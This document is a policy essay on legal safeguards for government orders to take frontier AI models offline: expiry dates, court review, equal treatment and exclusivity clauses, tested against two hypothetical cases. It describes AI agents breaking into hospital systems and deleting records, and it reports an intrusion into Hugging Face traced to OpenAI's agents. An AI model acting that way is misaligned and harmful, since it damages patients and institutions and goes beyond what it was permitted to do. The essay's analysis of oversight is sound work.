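Graded measures have reduced the harm from shutdowns but have not reliably shortened them. Kashmir's restrictions eased in stages, but the last stage, slow mobile data, lasted almost a year. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators normally warn a company, criticise it publicly and order a correction before they suspend its service.

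The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model for particular people, uses or channels, or only while a certain safeguard was missing. The Secretary could then block dangerous cybersecurity work and leave everything else running. But partial restrictions need the same expiry date and court review as a full shutdown. Otherwise an official could impose a mild restriction and leave it in place for years.

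A rule requiring officials to treat companies equally has almost no track record, although Iraq and the United States have each singled out one company. Rozenshtein notes that days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a power to block dangerous models should come with protection against "political favoritism".

Neither July bill contains such protection. The simplest version would require officials to compare the model they want to shut down with others of similar ability and explain why those could stay online. Requiring them to shut down every comparable model would be riskier, because an official could comply by shutting them all down, which would do far more damage.

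Making one procedure the only legal way to order a shutdown matters because officials tend to keep their older powers, as they did in India. The July FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause covers even the president, makes any action outside the procedure unenforceable, and lets the developer sue over it. But officials could avoid the clause by citing a different kind of danger.

Congress could close that gap by applying the same expiry and review rules to any emergency order that takes a frontier model offline on security grounds, whatever law officials use. The rules should not cover every legal action that affects a model, because they might then block an ordinary fraud case. Hashim and colleagues say Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. Prior approval under the Act would need similar rules.

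### Two test cases

The table gives a rough judgment of how each limit would affect two hypothetical cases. In the first, agents running on a developer's hosted model begin breaking into hospital systems and deleting records at 10 p.m. on a Sunday, and the developer hesitates to switch the model off. In the second, an official wants to punish a developer five weeks before an election and has found a minor jailbreak to use as a pretext.

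| Limit | Delay on Sunday night | Protection before the election |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tied to defined harm | Little, if imminent harm counts | Strong, if a court checks the facts |
| Published order with reasons | Minutes for a short statement | Exposes a weak case but doesn't block it |
| Expiry and a cap on renewals | None | Weak, since a short order can cover a campaign |
| Review by a court | None, if it comes afterwards | Strong, if the court can rule within days |
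| Prior court order | Possibly hours, without an emergency exception | Strong, unless the official abuses the exception |
| Graded measures | Serious, if officials must try each step in turn | Moderate |
| Right to disclose and contest | None | Moderate |
| Equal treatment | Little, if the comparison can follow later | Strong when rivals have the same flaw |
| One exclusive route | None, if the route covers the emergency | Strong |
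| Conditions for restarting | None | Moderate |

With no limits, the Secretary could phone the developer on Sunday and demand an immediate stop. All ten limits, properly drafted, might add an hour, because officials would also have to write a short statement of the harm and prove to the developer that the order was genuine. A judge could examine the order on Monday. Two drafting mistakes could be dangerous. A trigger that required deaths to have already occurred would make officials wait for them, and a duty to try throttling first would waste time while the agents kept working. The law should instead let officials order a full stop immediately if they have good reason to think nothing less would work.

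Other delays would probably matter more than the wait for a judge's signature, which is short by comparison. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. Under the July FRONTIER Act, licensed outside auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

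Stopping the model might not be enough either. Perez points out that its earlier instructions may still run on other systems, and that cutting the power can corrupt the logs investigators need. When the Conficker worm spread in 2008, a voluntary coalition of companies worked to contain it, but one participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez therefore wants a plan, agreed before a system goes into use, that binds every company whose help a shutdown would need. He also suggests delaying certain irreversible actions, so that a deleted file, for example, can be recovered for a time. In the hospital case, that would help far more than removing the right to go to court.

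Despite the July FRONTIER Act's detailed safeguards, a provisional order could outlast the election in the election case, where the vote is 35 days away. The official would need only a preliminary basis for the order. If the developer requested a hearing the same day, the Secretary would have 30 days to decide, and the order could stay in force for another seven, for a total of 37 days. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order and the developer would see the Secretary's evidence, but by then the campaign would be nearly over.

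No court could consider an ordinary challenge during that time. The July FRONTIER Act makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A claim that this order was retaliation for the company's speech would probably not qualify. The official could then let the order lapse without having to defend it in court.

Lieu's bill is better on this point because the developer could challenge an order directly in a federal appeals court, which could pause it. But the bill's loose loss-of-control trigger would make a bad order easier to defend, and the order would have no end date. Combining the bill's direct route to court with the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold and expiry dates would protect a developer better than either bill alone.

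With all ten limits in place, the official would have to persuade a judge within days that a minor jailbreak threatened a listed harm, and explain why rivals with the same flaw were still online. Most officials would probably not try. They might instead phone the company and hint at an order, which none of the limits prevents. A duty to log every request to withdraw or change a model, and to report the log to Congress, would make such calls riskier, though a determined official could leave a call out of the log.

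### If the ruler ignores the courts

These limits work only if the government obeys its own law. Myanmar's generals sent soldiers with wire cutters to cut internet connections, and the head of Sudan's regulator placed the commander-in-chief's decision above a court's. A similar ruler could send soldiers to a data centre even after the legal power to shut it down had expired.

Most governments that order shutdowns are not in that position. Indian officials stretched their rules, but they also wrote the orders, signed the confirmations and eventually published many of them. Such officials often respond to a clear rule that an outside body enforces, even if they resent it. Clear limits also make it easier to see when a leader starts to break the law. The National Emergencies Act forbids so little that a president acting under it rarely has to break it.

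Records keep some value even under a lawless ruler. Telenor's list of orders still shows what the junta demanded and when. Copies of AI shutdown orders should therefore go automatically to the developer, a court and Congress, so that no single office can destroy the only record.

Liability after a shutdown is less dependable, as the annulled Egyptian award over the 2011 blackout shows, but the law can still influence what companies do when they receive an order. Unlike California's rule for phone companies, an AI law could protect a developer that obeys a written, signed order but not one that acts on a phone call. Developers would then have a self-interested reason to insist on a written order, and an official who wanted to leave no evidence might hesitate to give one.

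Limits would delay an AI shutdown less than a network shutdown. Myanmar's junta took about two weeks to impose blackouts on a fixed schedule, partly because it needed engineers at many companies. Anthropic took both of its models offline in under five hours. A ruler who wanted to change what a model tells people, rather than just switch it off, would need much more help from skilled staff, so their refusal could be a stronger limit.

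Refusing a shutdown order is hard when soldiers are present, but more realistic when officials threaten fines or lost contracts. Perez reports that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies publicly called for an international ability to pace AI development. Signing a statement is much easier than disobeying an order, but it suggests that many of these employees are willing to take a public position together. California and Connecticut already protect safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. Those protections would not clearly cover an engineer who exposed a politically motivated shutdown, but Congress could extend them to that case.
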